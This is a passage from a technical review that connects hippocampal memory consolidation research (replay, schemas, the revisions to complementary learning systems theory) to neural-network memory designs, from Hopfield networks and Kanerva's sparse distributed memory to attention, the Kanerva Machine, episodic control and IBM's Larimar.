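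CA3 then sends the signal through a third region, CA1, to the entorhinal cortex, which spreads it to the neocortical areas that were active during the original event. The connections from CA3 to CA1 change quickly, to link the new code to the event. Those between CA1 and the entorhinal cortex change slowly, because an older code is useful only if it still leads back to the same neocortical pattern.

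Neocortical codes change as the neocortex learns, so an old hippocampal record could end up pointing to a pattern that no longer exists. Kumaran and colleagues call this the index maintenance problem and list it as unsolved. A language model with frozen weights does not have this problem, because its internal codes stay the same.

### Replay in sharp-wave ripples

The best evidence that the hippocampus also brings memories back unprompted, as the 1995 theory requires, comes from rodents at rest or asleep. Their hippocampus produces short bursts of synchronised firing called sharp-wave ripples, in which a sharp dip in voltage is overlaid with an oscillation of about 150 cycles a second. The bursts appear to start in CA3 and spread as far as the neocortex. Hippocampal place cells each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. During a ripple, they fire in the same order as when the animal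 moved through those spots, but about 20 times faster.

The speed of replay probably helps learning. Connections strengthen most readily between neurons that fire close together in time, and replay brings together spikes that were too far apart in the original experience. The speed also lets the brain replay one event many times in a single sleep. According to *From Correlation to Causation*, a review of work on episodic memory, the ripples are precisely timed with two slower rhythms of deep sleep, one of which arises in the neocortex.

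Recordings have found replay in the entorhinal and visual cortex that matches replay in the hippocampus. Rats consolidated memories poorly when experimenters disrupted their ripples, and so did mice when experimenters blocked the output of CA3 after training them to fear a place. These results show that lasting memory depends on ripples. They are weaker evidence that the memory ends up in the neocortex, since disrupting ripples might also harm a memory that stays in the hippocampus.

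Replay sometimes departs from what the animal experienced. Some sequences join pieces of separate journeys into a shortcut the animal has never taken, and others run through places it has seen but never visited. Sequences that lead to a reward are replayed more often. The 1995 theory included none of this, but some of it became important when McClelland and others revised the theory.

### Rats that learned in a single trial

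If the neocortex has to learn slowly to protect existing knowledge, a new memory should depend on the hippocampus for weeks at least. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, reported a case in which a new memory stopped depending on the hippocampus within two days. They trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with six small wells of sand. At the start of each trial, a rat received a piece of flavoured food, such as banana or bacon, in a box at the side. It then had to find the one well that held more of that flavour. Each flavour was always in the same well, and the rats had one trial per flavour in each session. They improved gradually and were reliably above chance from the tenth session on. Rats whose hippocampus was removed before training never learned the task.

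After about a month, the trained rats had what psychologists call a schema, an organised body of knowledge into which new facts can fit. The experimenters then replaced two of the six pairs with new flavours in new wells nearby and gave the rats a single trial with each. A day later, the rats dug mainly at the right well. The next day, ten of the 18 rats had surgery that destroyed about 90 percent of the hippocampus, and the other eight had a sham operation. After recovering, both groups remembered the two new pairs as well as the old ones. But when the experimenters introduced two more pairs, only the rats with an intact hippocampus could learn them.

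Rats that had surgery three hours after learning the new pairs did not remember them, so the memories became able to survive the surgery between three and 48 hours after learning. In an unfamiliar arena, experienced rats learned six new pairs no faster than they had learned the first six, so they had not simply become better at the task. Nine rats also trained in two rooms over the same period. In one room each flavour kept its place, and in the other the experimenters reshuffled the flavours every two sessions. Both rooms became familiar, but the rats could learn new pairs in one trial only in the room with the stable layout.

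Critics suggested that the cortex might have held the new memories from the start, and that early surgery interrupted the strengthening of connections there. The experimenters disagreed in *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?* (2008), citing data from their original paper, and proposed experiments that could settle the question. Either explanation is a problem for the 1995 theory, because in both the neocortex stores something new within two days. In *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), the group reported that learning new pairs in the familiar arena switched on genes in part of the prefrontal cortex, and that these genes are linked to changes in connections. Drugs acting on that area blocked both new learning and recall.

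### McClelland's reply

The penguin in the 1995 simulations conflicted with what the network already knew about birds, whereas the new flavours did not conflict with anything the rats knew. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory*, pointed out that the 1995 paper had never tested new items that fitted existing knowledge, and tested such items on the same kind of network. The network first learned about eight plants and animals over 1,000 sweeps. McClelland then trained it on a single new item: a trout that swims like other fish, a cardinal that flies like other birds, or the penguin. Without interleaving, the network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly and with little damage to its other knowledge. It learned the penguin more slowly and with much more damage.

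A second simulation was modeled on the 2011 gene experiment. In one condition the network saw the trout or the cardinal together with familiar animals. In the other it saw three impossible creatures, one of which was both a plant and a fish and could sing. After five rounds of training, the average error on the relevant outputs had dropped from 0.81 to 0.47 for the consistent items, but only from 0.862 to about 0.825 for the impossible ones. The learning rate was the same in both conditions.

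To find out why, McClelland compared the net change in each weight leading to the network's internal codes with the total distance that weight had moved. A weight that always moves in the same direction scores 1 on this measure, and one that keeps reversing scores close to 0. The score was 0.93 for the consistent items and 0.27 for the impossible ones. Every fact about the trout pushed its code towards the code the network already had for fish. The facts about the impossible creatures pushed in conflicting directions and largely cancelled out.

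McClelland then froze every weight except those leading from the new item's input unit. After 20 rounds, all the outputs for the trout were closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. The outputs for the penguin had not all reached that point after 100 rounds. So the network could learn about the trout mostly by linking a new name to a code it already had, and no other animal uses those links. The penguin needs a code that the network lacks, which means changing weights that other animals use. The rats' task may have been similar to learning about the trout. The rats could not have predicted where a new flavour would be, but they already knew the layout of the arena and only had to link the flavour to a place within it.

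The network matches the rats only loosely in places. McClelland's five rounds stand for one real experience plus a few replays that nobody observed. The network's output weights also changed substantially when it was presented with the impossible creatures, whereas the rats' cortex showed no more gene activity in an unfamiliar arena than with old pairs. McClelland took this as a sign that the real neocortex is better protected than the network. One possible mechanism comes from a simpler network, in which a unit's weights change in proportion to its activity. Unfamiliar patterns produce only weak activity, so the weights change little at first.

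*Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* describes later experiments, with faces and places, nouns and adjectives, and film clips, in which people also learned material better when it fit a schema. Stronger claims have less support. In a procedure called fast mapping, people see a familiar animal next to an unfamiliar one and work out which is the numbat from a question such as whether the numbat's tail is pointing up. *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics* describes reports that amnesic patients learned names this way, which would mean that the neocortex can learn arbitrary facts almost unaided. Kumaran and colleagues note that three other studies failed to find the effect. They are also cautious about studies in which one night's sleep changed how people used newly learned words, because sleep might have strengthened traces that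 were still in the hippocampus.

### Generalisation inside the hippocampus

In the 1995 theory, generalisation happens in the neocortex and takes time. Yet people and animals can combine separate events within a single session, and the hippocampus is involved when they do. In one test of this, volunteers see objects A and B together, and later B and C. They then have to work out that A and C go together, without having seen them side by side.

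One explanation is that the hippocampus merges the two events when it stores the second, so that a single code covers A, B and C. In Kumaran and McClelland's 2012 model, REMERGE, the hippocampus instead keeps the two events separate and combines them during recall. The model has one layer of units for the objects and another for the stored pairs. The layers are connected in both directions, and the pair units compete with one another.

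As a simplified example, suppose the model has stored the pairs AB, BC and AD, and the test shows A and C, each with a strength of 1. Each pair contains one of the objects shown, so each receives 1 and the three are tied. Every active pair then sends a signal of 0.5 back to its members. B receives 0.5 from both AB and BC, so it reaches 1, while D receives only 0.5 from AD. On the next pass, AB and BC each receive 2 and AD receives 1.5. Competition widens this gap until AB, BC and B are active together and AD and D fall silent. The model has then linked A and C, although no stored trace contains both. The brain has a pathway that could carry this signal, from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex and back.

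Schapiro and colleagues (2017) further weakened the original division between the two systems. In their model, the hippocampus has two pathways that learn at different speeds. The faster one, through the dentate gyrus and CA3, stores single events with well-separated codes, as in the original theory. The slower one runs directly from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. It uses overlapping codes and learns in smaller steps, though still much faster than the neocortex. Within a single session, it can learn regularities such as which shapes tend to follow one another in a long sequence.

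In REMERGE, separate records of events are enough, because the model generalises across them when a question arrives. In the 2017 model, gradual changes to shared connections have already produced some of that generalisation. Kumaran and colleagues judged that the experiments so far could not show whether the brain combines memories at storage or at recall, and thought it might do both.

### The 2016 revision

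Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland brought these replies together in 2016 and revised the theory. They dropped the claim that the neocortex always learns slowly. In the revised theory, its speed depends on existing knowledge, and only material that conflicts with that knowledge needs slow, interleaved learning. They also accepted, based on REMERGE, that the hippocampus plays a larger part in generalisation. They wrote that these changes soften the theory's strict division between a fast learner of items and a slow learner of structure.

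The third change concerned replay. Kumaran and colleagues built on evidence that replay favours rewarding events, and proposed that the hippocampus uses it to keep the neocortex from learning strictly in proportion to how often events happen. Their example is a child who knows that dogs are generally friendly and then meets a frightening, aggressive one. Under proportional learning, this encounter would have little effect after hundreds with friendly dogs. Replaying the encounter more often gives it more weight.

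Suppose, for illustration, that the child has met 200 dogs and one was aggressive. If every meeting is replayed equally often, the aggressive dog appears in 0.5 percent of replays. If that meeting is replayed 20 times as often as each of the others, it accounts for 20 out of 219 replays, or about 9 percent. The child would become more careful, but would also overestimate how many dogs are dangerous. Kumaran and colleagues list this kind of bias among their open questions, and suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder may be an extreme case, in which a repeatedly reactivated memory comes to dominate. Replaying some experiences more than others also helped artificial networks that learn to play video games.

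### How much should be consolidated

Many events mix features that will recur with features that won't. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, asked what happens if the neocortex learns all of them. In their model, a "teacher" stands for the world and produces examples, each a set of inputs and a noisy output. A "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and records the examples immediately. A "student" stands for the neocortex and learns by gradient updates from the examples the notebook replays. In the main simulations, the notebook held 100 examples and the student had 100 inputs.

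When the teacher had no noise, more replay always improved both the student's memory of the examples and its predictions on new ones. With some noise, more replay improved predictions at first and then made them worse, because the student began to learn the noise in its examples, which is called overfitting. With a lot of noise, even a little replay could make predictions worse.

A student with one weight shows why. Suppose that the true value of the weight varies from case to case around zero with variance $S$, and that the student sees one example of it, blurred by noise of variance $N$. If the student starts at zero and moves a fraction $f$ of the way to what it saw, its average squared error is

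$$(1-f)^2 S + f^2 N$$

The first term is the real structure that it has failed to learn, and the second is the noise that it has taken in. The error is smallest when

$$f = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

With no noise, the student should copy the example exactly. If the signal is four times as strong as the noise ($S=4$, $N=1$), it should move 80 percent of the way toward the example, which gives an error of 0.8, compared with 1 for copying and 4 for leaving the weight unchanged. If the signal is a twentieth of the noise ($S=0.05$, $N=1$), it should move less than 5 percent of the way. Copying would then give an error of 1, 20 times the error from leaving the weight unchanged.

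Sun, Advani and colleagues therefore proposed that consolidation stops when more of it would make predictions worse. Details that aren't consolidated into the neocortex can stay in the hippocampus permanently. In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. She should learn for the long term that strawberries are sweet and that some birds swim, but remember that her father's shirt matched the strawberries only as part of her memory of that day. An arbitrary fact can still be perfectly predictable, such as the name of France's capital.

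The idea might also explain why lesion studies disagree. When the researchers removed the notebook at different times, predictable material produced the classic gradient, while unpredictable material led to equally severe loss of old and recent memories. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of a real experiment, so for now it is easier to fit the theory to past results than to test it against them. The theory also has trouble explaining why similar procedures gave different results, as when Sutherland's laboratory and Kim and Fanselow's both trained rats to fear a place.

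Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, started from the fact that people rebuild memories instead of playing them back. In their model, a hippocampal network stores images after one exposure. To simulate replay, the network is given random noise, which makes it output stored images. These images train a generative network, which learns to produce realistic examples of its training data. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers that might describe, for example, an object's shape and colour, and learns to rebuild the image from that list. After training on 10,000 replayed pictures of simple coloured scenes, the generative network could fill in an incomplete picture without the hippocampal network.

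The short lists served as a form of semantic memory. As training continued, a simple classifier got better at reading an object's shape from them, although nobody had trained the network to report shapes. The network also made mistakes similar to people's. It redrew handwritten digits to look more typical of their kind. After storing a list of related words, it often recalled a related word that wasn't on the list, and, like people, did so more often for longer lists.

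A second version of the model stores only the parts of a scene that the generative network predicts badly, along with a summary of the rest. This saves space in the hippocampus and means that a memory can be distorted immediately, before it is consolidated. The 2023 model by Sun, Advani and colleagues also keeps the surprising parts of an event in the hippocampus, but it does so because unpredictable details would spoil the neocortex's predictions. In Spens and Burgess's model, these details can eventually move to the neocortex, once the generative network has improved enough to rebuild them. Spens and Burgess did not simulate forgetting or a limit on the size of the hippocampal store, so their model shows no downside to keeping everything.

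Researchers have since modelled consolidation with techniques from language models. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, a simulated hippocampus stores 500 short stories in compressed form. A generative network reconstructs the stories and then trains on its own reconstructions. The network's versions get closer to the stored stories but keep some distortions.

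### Whether episodes ever leave the hippocampus

All these models keep the idea that the hippocampus trains the neocortex, but Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch disputed what the training achieves. Under their 1997 multiple trace theory, a detailed memory of an event always depends on the hippocampus. Each time a person recalls the event, the brain stores another trace of it in both the hippocampus and the neocortex. After complete damage to the hippocampus, the person keeps factual knowledge but loses the detail.

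This gives another explanation of the gradient in amnesia. Old memories have had more chances to be recalled, so they have more traces, and some are likely to survive partial damage. Suppose an injury destroys each trace with probability one half. A recent memory with one trace has a 50 percent chance of surviving, and an old one with five traces has a 97 percent chance. If the injury destroys the whole hippocampus, neither survives. The size of the injury should therefore matter a great deal, so Sutherland's suspicion of incomplete lesions is relevant here too, though he explains the gradient differently. In a patient with partial damage, a memory with many traces would also be hard to tell from a consolidated one.

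Two later theories keep Nadel and Moscovitch's main claim. In trace transformation theory, the gist of a memory develops in the neocortex while the details stay in the hippocampus. In contextual binding theory, the hippocampus permanently links the items in an event to their context. Its proponents attribute much forgetting to interference from events with similar contexts, and argue that sleep helps memory partly because no new events occur to cause interference.

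The evidence remains mixed. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* cites brain-imaging studies in which the hippocampus became less active, and the neocortex more active, as memories aged. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective*, published in 2025, cites other imaging studies in which the hippocampus was active when people recalled vivid events from any period of their lives. It also cites studies of people and animals in which hippocampal damage impaired both old and recent memories. Activity during recall doesn't prove that recall depends on the hippocampus, but the lesion results are stronger evidence that it does.

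By then, many researchers no longer saw consolidation as a simple transfer. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes it as a continuing process that changes the memory and sometimes still involves the hippocampus. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* compares the standard theory with multiple trace theory and with a third account, in which the same groups of hippocampal and neocortical cells stay active together. *To update or to create?*, a 2024 review, describes a model in which the hippocampus matters less as a learner goes from novice to expert. *From Correlation to Causation*, from 2025, still presents the transfer away from the hippocampus as the widely accepted view. In 2026, Sutherland described his failures to find a gradient in rats.

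The rival theories disagree about whether the fast store in the hippocampus holds memories temporarily or permanently, but none denies that the hippocampus learns fast or that the neocortex extracts general knowledge. For an engineer who takes the brain as a guide, the first view suggests moving stored items into a model's weights and then deleting them from the store, and the second suggests keeping them. Sun, Advani and colleagues propose designing tasks that vary how predictable the material is and measuring how much of each memory survives without the hippocampus, which would be a more direct test than comparing old studies.

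## Memory modules for neural networks before language models

Before anyone attached a fast memory store to a large language model, researchers had worked out two ways for such a store to hold its items. A distributed store superimposes all its items in the same set of numbers, much as the hippocampus holds many memories in the same connections. A separate-record store keeps each experience as its own entry.

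### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a distributed memory that recovers a whole item from part of it, as the hippocampus does in pattern completion. In his example, the stored item is a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should return the full reference when given only "& Wannier, (1941)", even if the name is misspelled "Vannier".

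In Hopfield's network every unit connects to every other, and each is either on or off, written here as +1 and −1. To store a pattern, the network adds to the weight between each pair of units the product of their two values. With several patterns, numbered by $\mu$, the weight between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\mu} x_i^{\mu}\, x_j^{\mu}$$

The weight between two units rises by 1 for each pattern in which they agree and falls by 1 for each in which they differ. The network can store a pattern after one exposure, without computing an error or gradient. To recall a pattern, it starts from the cue and updates one unit at a time. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the value +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

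Suppose the network has stored the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the cue is (+1, +1, −1, +1), with the last unit wrong. The last unit has weights of −1, −1 and +1 to the others, so the weighted sum of their values is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, and it switches to −1. The other three units keep their values, so the network recovers the stored pattern.

Hopfield showed that each update either lowers a quantity he called the energy or leaves it unchanged, so the network must eventually come to rest. The stored patterns are resting points, and a cue near one of them usually leads to it. In simulations with 30 units and five patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 percent of the time when the cue had five or fewer wrong units. With 12 wrong units, it reached the nearest pattern about 20 percent of the time.

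Stored patterns interfere with one another, which limits how many the network can store. In a network of 100 units, the pattern being recalled contributes 99 to a unit's total, always in the right direction, while every other pattern adds a random amount. With five stored patterns, these random amounts typically sum to about 20, usually too little to cause errors. With 15, they typically sum to about 37 and occasionally outweigh the 99, and each wrong unit makes further errors more likely. In Hopfield's simulations, whose units took the values 0 and 1 and were somewhat noisier, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half settled within five errors of the right pattern, and the rest ended in quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

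Adding patterns beyond that limit makes all of them irretrievable. Hopfield avoided this by capping every weight, for example at ±3, so that old patterns fade as new ones arrive and recent ones remain retrievable. The calculation also assumes that the patterns are unrelated. Similar patterns push a unit's total in the same direction instead of cancelling out, so such a store needs something like the pattern separation that the dentate gyrus provides.

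### Sparse distributed memory

Hopfield's limit depends on the length of the items, because a network for 100-bit patterns has only 100 units. Pentti Kanerva removed this restriction in a model of human long-term memory that he published as a book in 1988. Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, compares the model with ordinary computer memory, in which each address leads to one location. His addresses are strings of 1,000 bits. Nobody could build a location for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible addresses, so the memory has perhaps a million locations, with addresses chosen at random.

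To store a word, the memory activates every location whose address differs from the given address by at most a set number of bits, and adds the word to each of them. Each location has one counter for each bit of the word, which goes up for a 1 and down for a 0, and all the words written there share these counters. To read, the memory activates the locations near the cue, adds up their counters for each bit, and outputs a 1 wherever the total is positive.

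A rough calculation shows why this works. With a limit of 451 differing bits, an address activates about 1,000 of the million locations. Suppose the memory holds 10,000 random words, each stored at its own address, and the cue is one of them with 100 bits wrong. The cue activates about a quarter of the locations that hold the right word, but shares only about one location with any other word. The right word therefore gets enough votes to leave only about 40 wrong bits in the output. Using the output as the next cue usually leaves at most one wrong bit.

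Kanerva also stored nine versions of a circle, drawn on a grid of 256 bits, each with 20 percent of its bits corrupted. When he gave the memory a tenth noisy version, it returned a nearly clean circle that he had never stored. The noise in the nine versions cancelled out in the shared counters, and the common shape remained. A fast store can therefore extract some general structure because its items overlap. In another demonstration, Kanerva stored each item at the address of the previous one, so the memory could continue a sequence from any point.

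Adding locations raises the capacity of this memory without lengthening the items. But according to *Comparison Between Kanerva's SDM and Hopfield‐type Neural Networks* (1988), the information stored is proportional to the number of connections, with the same constant for Kanerva's memory and Hopfield networks. Kanerva's memory exceeds the Hopfield limit on the number of items by using more hardware. His analysis also assumed random data. Real images and sentences cluster, so they would crowd some locations and leave others almost unused.

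### Modern Hopfield networks and attention

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the confusion in the original network to how weakly it distinguishes a close match from a poor one. Its energy can be written as a sum over the stored patterns,

$$E = -\sum_{\mu} F(\text{overlap}_{\mu}), \qquad F(x) = x^{n}$$

where the overlap is the number of units that agree with the pattern minus the number that disagree, and $n = 2$ gives Hopfield's network of 1982. With 100 units, the right pattern has an overlap of 100, and an unrelated one typically has an overlap of about 10 in either direction. Squaring makes the right pattern's contribution 100 times as large as an unrelated one's, and cubing makes it 1,000 times as large, so many more patterns fit before their combined noise drowns the signal. Krotov and Hopfield's formula for recall without errors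 gives about 11 patterns for 100 units when $n = 2$, about 360 when $n = 3$ and about 7,200 when $n = 4$.

They also trained such a network to recognise handwritten digits. Gradient updates on 60,000 examples shaped the memories, so this was slow learning. With a small $n$, each memory captured a feature that several digits shared, and with a large $n$, many memories looked like whole digits. The same design can blend many memories or pick out one, depending on $n$, which sets how sharply the network favours the best match.

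Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the idea to patterns made of ordinary numbers instead of on-off values. Their network compares the cue $\xi$ with every stored pattern $x_i$ by multiplying them element by element and adding up the products. It turns the resulting scores $s_i$ into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the patterns:

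$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}, \qquad \xi_{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i\, x_i$$

$\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favor the stored pattern with the highest score. For example, if the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cue (0.9, 0.3) has scores of 0.9 and 0.3. At $\beta = 1$, the first pattern gets about 65 percent of the weight, and the output is the blend (0.65, 0.35). At $\beta = 10$, it gets 99.75 percent, and the output is almost exactly the first pattern.

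Feeding the output back in widens the difference. At a sharpness of 10, the first pattern's weight rises to 99.995 percent. At a sharpness of 1, it falls to 57 percent and then 54 percent, and the network drifts towards the plain average, (0.5, 0.5). Ramsauer and colleagues proved that, in general, one step usually retrieves a single pattern with very small error when the patterns are well separated for the chosen sharpness, and that otherwise the network settles on an average of several or all of them.

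This retrieval step has the same form as attention, the central operation in the transformer, which is the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer represents each word or word fragment in its context as a list of numbers, and from each list it computes a query, a key and a value. It scores a query against all the keys, turns the scores into weights with the formula above, and returns the weighted average of the values. The sharpness is $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the keys. The keys correspond to the stored patterns and the query to the cue. The main difference is that a Hopfield network returns the pattern it matched, while attention returns a value that training has linked to the matched key. A language model therefore retrieves from an associative memory when it reads its context, and that memory lasts only as long as the context does.

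Attention and modern Hopfield networks keep a separate entry for each pattern $x_i$ because the formula uses each one individually, so storage grows with the number of patterns. Hopfield's original network superimposes all its patterns in a fixed number of weights. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) looks for a more compact alternative to these separate entries.

The number of patterns that Ramsauer and colleagues' network can store grows exponentially with pattern length, but this growth rate describes capacity better for long patterns than for short ones. In the two cases where they work out the constants, their formula guarantees storage of only about seven random patterns of length 20 and about 11 of length 75. Researchers are still trying to raise the capacity of these networks, as in *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026).

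### The Kanerva Machine

Hopfield and Kanerva gave every new item the same influence on the shared numbers, however much was already stored in them. *The Kanerva Machine* (Wu, Wayne and colleagues, 2018) instead treats writing to memory as inference. Its memory is a grid of numbers, and the system keeps both a best estimate of the grid and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Each new item is evidence about what the grid should contain, and the system uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, to calculate how far to change the estimate.

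A trained neural network, the encoder, first turns an item such as an image into a short code $z$. The system also computes a set of weights $w$ that spread the item over the rows of the grid. Reading with those weights returns the weighted sum of the rows. To write, the system compares this reading with $z$ and corrects the estimate $R$ in proportion to the difference:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + g\,(z - w^{\top}R), \qquad g = \frac{U w}{w^{\top} U w + \sigma^2}$$

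Here $U$ holds the uncertainty about the rows, $\sigma^2$ is the noise expected in each item, and $g$ acts as a learning rate. Each write lowers the uncertainty about the rows the item used.

The memory learns faster in rows that hold less. For example, a grid might have two rows, each holding a single number that starts at 0 with an uncertainty of 1, and the noise might also be 1. The first item has the code 2 and uses only the first row. The learning rate is 1/2, so that row moves to 1 and its uncertainty falls to 1/2. A second item with the code 4 uses the same row. The rate is now 1/3, and the row moves to 2, the average of its starting value and the two items. If a third item uses only the second row, the first row does not change, and the rate is 1/2 again because the second row has not been used before.

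In the real system, each item is stored across many rows, and items overlap. Gradient updates on the whole dataset train the encoder, the decoder that turns codes back into images, and the starting state of the memory. Writing an item then takes one calculation and does not change these trained parts. Wu and colleagues describe the result as slow-learning networks joined to a fast-adapting memory, the same division of labour as in complementary learning systems theory.

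Wu and colleagues trained the Kanerva Machine on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 examples each. Its memory had 64 rows of 100 numbers and stored 32 randomly chosen images at a time. On a standard measure of error in predicting images, where lower is better, it scored 68.3, compared with 112.7 for the same encoder and decoder without the memory. Wu and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because the memory had already stored the images.

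A better test compared the Kanerva Machine with the Differentiable Neural Computer, a 2016 network that tends to put each item in its own slot, on storing and retrieving the same images. Only two of six training runs with the Differentiable Neural Computer's best settings got the error down to about 100, while the Kanerva Machine got below 70 with every setting tried. The Kanerva Machine still did better when the two had to store many more than 32 images. It could also restore images with a block missing by feeding its output back in, as Kanerva's memory did, although it sometimes produced a plausible but wrong character.

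*Product Kanerva Machines* (2020) divided the single shared grid into several smaller memories, which could specialise and took less computation. *Kanerva++* (2021) replaced the probabilistic memory with a plain grid of numbers and found that this performed better and was easier to train.

The generative pseudoinverse memory of Pham and colleagues (2021) also treats the memory as plain numbers. According to *Larimar* (Das, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024), it replaces the Bayesian inference with a least-squares calculation, which finds the grid whose readings differ least from the stored codes. The two methods are closely related. In the example above, the final value of the first row, 2, is also the number with the smallest total squared distance from 0, 2 and 4. Das and colleagues adopted this calculation for a language model.

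### Replay buffers and episodic control

Other researchers kept whole experiences as separate records, mostly in programs that learn by trial and error. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, the first neural network to play a wide variety of Atari video games at a human level. It learned to estimate how much reward would follow from each possible move. DQN stored its recent experiences in a replay buffer, recording the situation, the move, the reward and the situation that followed. While it played, it repeatedly trained on random records from the buffer, whereas ordinary training would have used each moment of play once to adjust the weights and then discarded it.

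In their 2016 update of CLS, Kumaran and colleagues compared this buffer to the hippocampus and credited it with two benefits. The program could reuse each experience many times, so it learned more from each minute of play. Random sampling also mixed moments from different stages of a game, which kept the network from training on a long run of nearly identical situations. This is interleaved learning in the sense of the 1995 theory. When DeepMind switched replay off, DQN's performance dropped to at best about 30 percent of its normal level. That drop reflects the loss of both benefits, so it does not measure how much experience the reuse saved.

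DQN uses the buffer only for training and chooses moves using only its weights. In 2007, Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan proposed that the hippocampus might also guide behaviour directly, by recalling what worked last time. Kumaran and colleagues note that this could be useful when an animal has little experience of its surroundings.

Charles Blundell and colleagues at DeepMind built a program based on this idea in 2016, under the name episodic control. For each situation and move, the program recorded the highest total reward that had followed. In a familiar situation, it chose the move with the highest recorded reward. In a new situation, it estimated each move's reward by averaging the records from the most similar situations. It found successful strategies much faster than the leading deep learning programs of the time and ended with higher scores on some of the harder tasks.

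Suppose a program has learned that, in a certain situation, it can expect 50 points from turning right and none from turning left, then tries left once and earns 400. Episodic control records the 400 and turns left the next time it is in that situation. A slow learner with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its estimate for left to only 40, so it keeps turning right. If it replays the experience once, the estimate rises to 76 and it switches to left. But if the 400 points were a fluke, a program that remembers only the best result will keep expecting them.

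Neural Episodic Control (Pritzel and colleagues, 2017), also from DeepMind, combined the approaches. A network slowly learned how to describe situations, while a quickly updated table stored the value of each move. This system too learned much faster than other general-purpose programs. The drawback, as Wu and colleagues observe, is that such a memory has to grow with the number of experiences it stores.

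Stored cases help less as the slow learner improves. In *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, Jain and Lindsey trained a network on vision and control tasks, using both an episodic memory and ordinary statistical learning. The episodic memory helped most early on, and the network relied on it less as training continued, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the memory network, a 2014 program that answered questions about short stories by storing each sentence as a separate record. When asked where the milk was, it found the most similar sentence, "Joe left the milk". It then searched again using both the question and that sentence, found that Joe had travelled to the office, and answered "the office". The network learned to judge similarity slowly, from a large body of text, but it could answer questions about a new story as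 soon as it had stored the sentences.

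## Larimar: a language model with a distributed episodic store

In 2024, Das and colleagues at IBM built Larimar by connecting a least-squares memory to a language model. They wanted a quick way to give a trained model new facts. Training the model further on each fact risks catastrophic interference, so Larimar writes the fact into a separate matrix in one calculation and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

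Das and colleagues took this division of labour from the 2016 version of CLS. The grid plays the role of the hippocampus, and the language model plays the role of the neocortex. But Larimar has no counterpart to replay, and nothing in the grid ever reaches the model's weights. The grid affects the model only while the model is answering, which is closer to Lengyel and Dayan's proposal that the hippocampus can guide behaviour directly.

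### How a fact reaches the model

Larimar has an encoder, a memory and a decoder. When a user stores a sentence such as "The meeting is on Thursday", the encoder, a BERT-large network, turns it into a code of 768 numbers. Larimar adds this code to the memory, a grid of 512 rows and 768 columns. The decoder is the language model that writes the answers. Das and colleagues built versions with two decoders that are small by current standards, GPT-2 large and GPT-J, which has about six billion weights.

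Later the user types "The meeting is on". The encoder turns these words into a code, which Larimar uses to read from the grid. The result, called the read-out, is again a list of 768 numbers, ideally the code of the full sentence. The decoder then uses the read-out to continue the prompt.

The read-out enters the decoder through its cache. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Larimar multiplies the read-out by a trained matrix to produce an extra cache entry for each decoder layer. The decoder attends to these entries as if they came from an extra token before the prompt.

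This technique comes from *OPTIMUS* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which joined BERT to GPT-2 so that a single vector could steer the writing of a whole sentence. The researchers compared adding the vector to the decoder's input with giving every layer its own version to attend to. The second method worked significantly better, and they suspected this was because each layer could then use the vector directly.

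The decoder receives one extra entry no matter how many facts the grid holds, so answering doesn't slow down as facts accumulate. A fact in the grid reaches the model much as a note in its context would, but as a compressed code instead of words.

### Training once, on ordinary text

Das and colleagues first train the encoder, the decoder, the matrix that feeds the cache, and an initial grid, $M_0$, together. They cut WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into 7.6 million chunks of 64 tokens and group the chunks into episodes. In the reported results, an episode had 16 chunks for the smaller model and five for the larger one. The encoder turns each chunk into a code, Larimar writes the whole episode to the grid, and the decoder has to reproduce each chunk from what Larimar reads back.

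The training program adjusts the weights to reduce a sum of four errors:

$$L = L_{\text{memory}} + a\,L_{\text{code}} + b\,L_{\text{spread}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

- $L_{\text{memory}}$ is the decoder's error when it reproduces a chunk from the read-out.
- $L_{\text{code}}$ is its error when it works from the encoder's code directly, without the grid. This pushes the encoder to put enough information about the chunk into the code.
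- $L_{\text{spread}}$ grows as the weights used for reading the grid depart from a bell curve centred on zero. Its purpose is to make random reading weights produce sensible codes too, so that the memory can generate new examples.
- $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary error in predicting the next token of the decoder's original kind of training text. It keeps the decoder from losing its general ability while it learns to use the grid.

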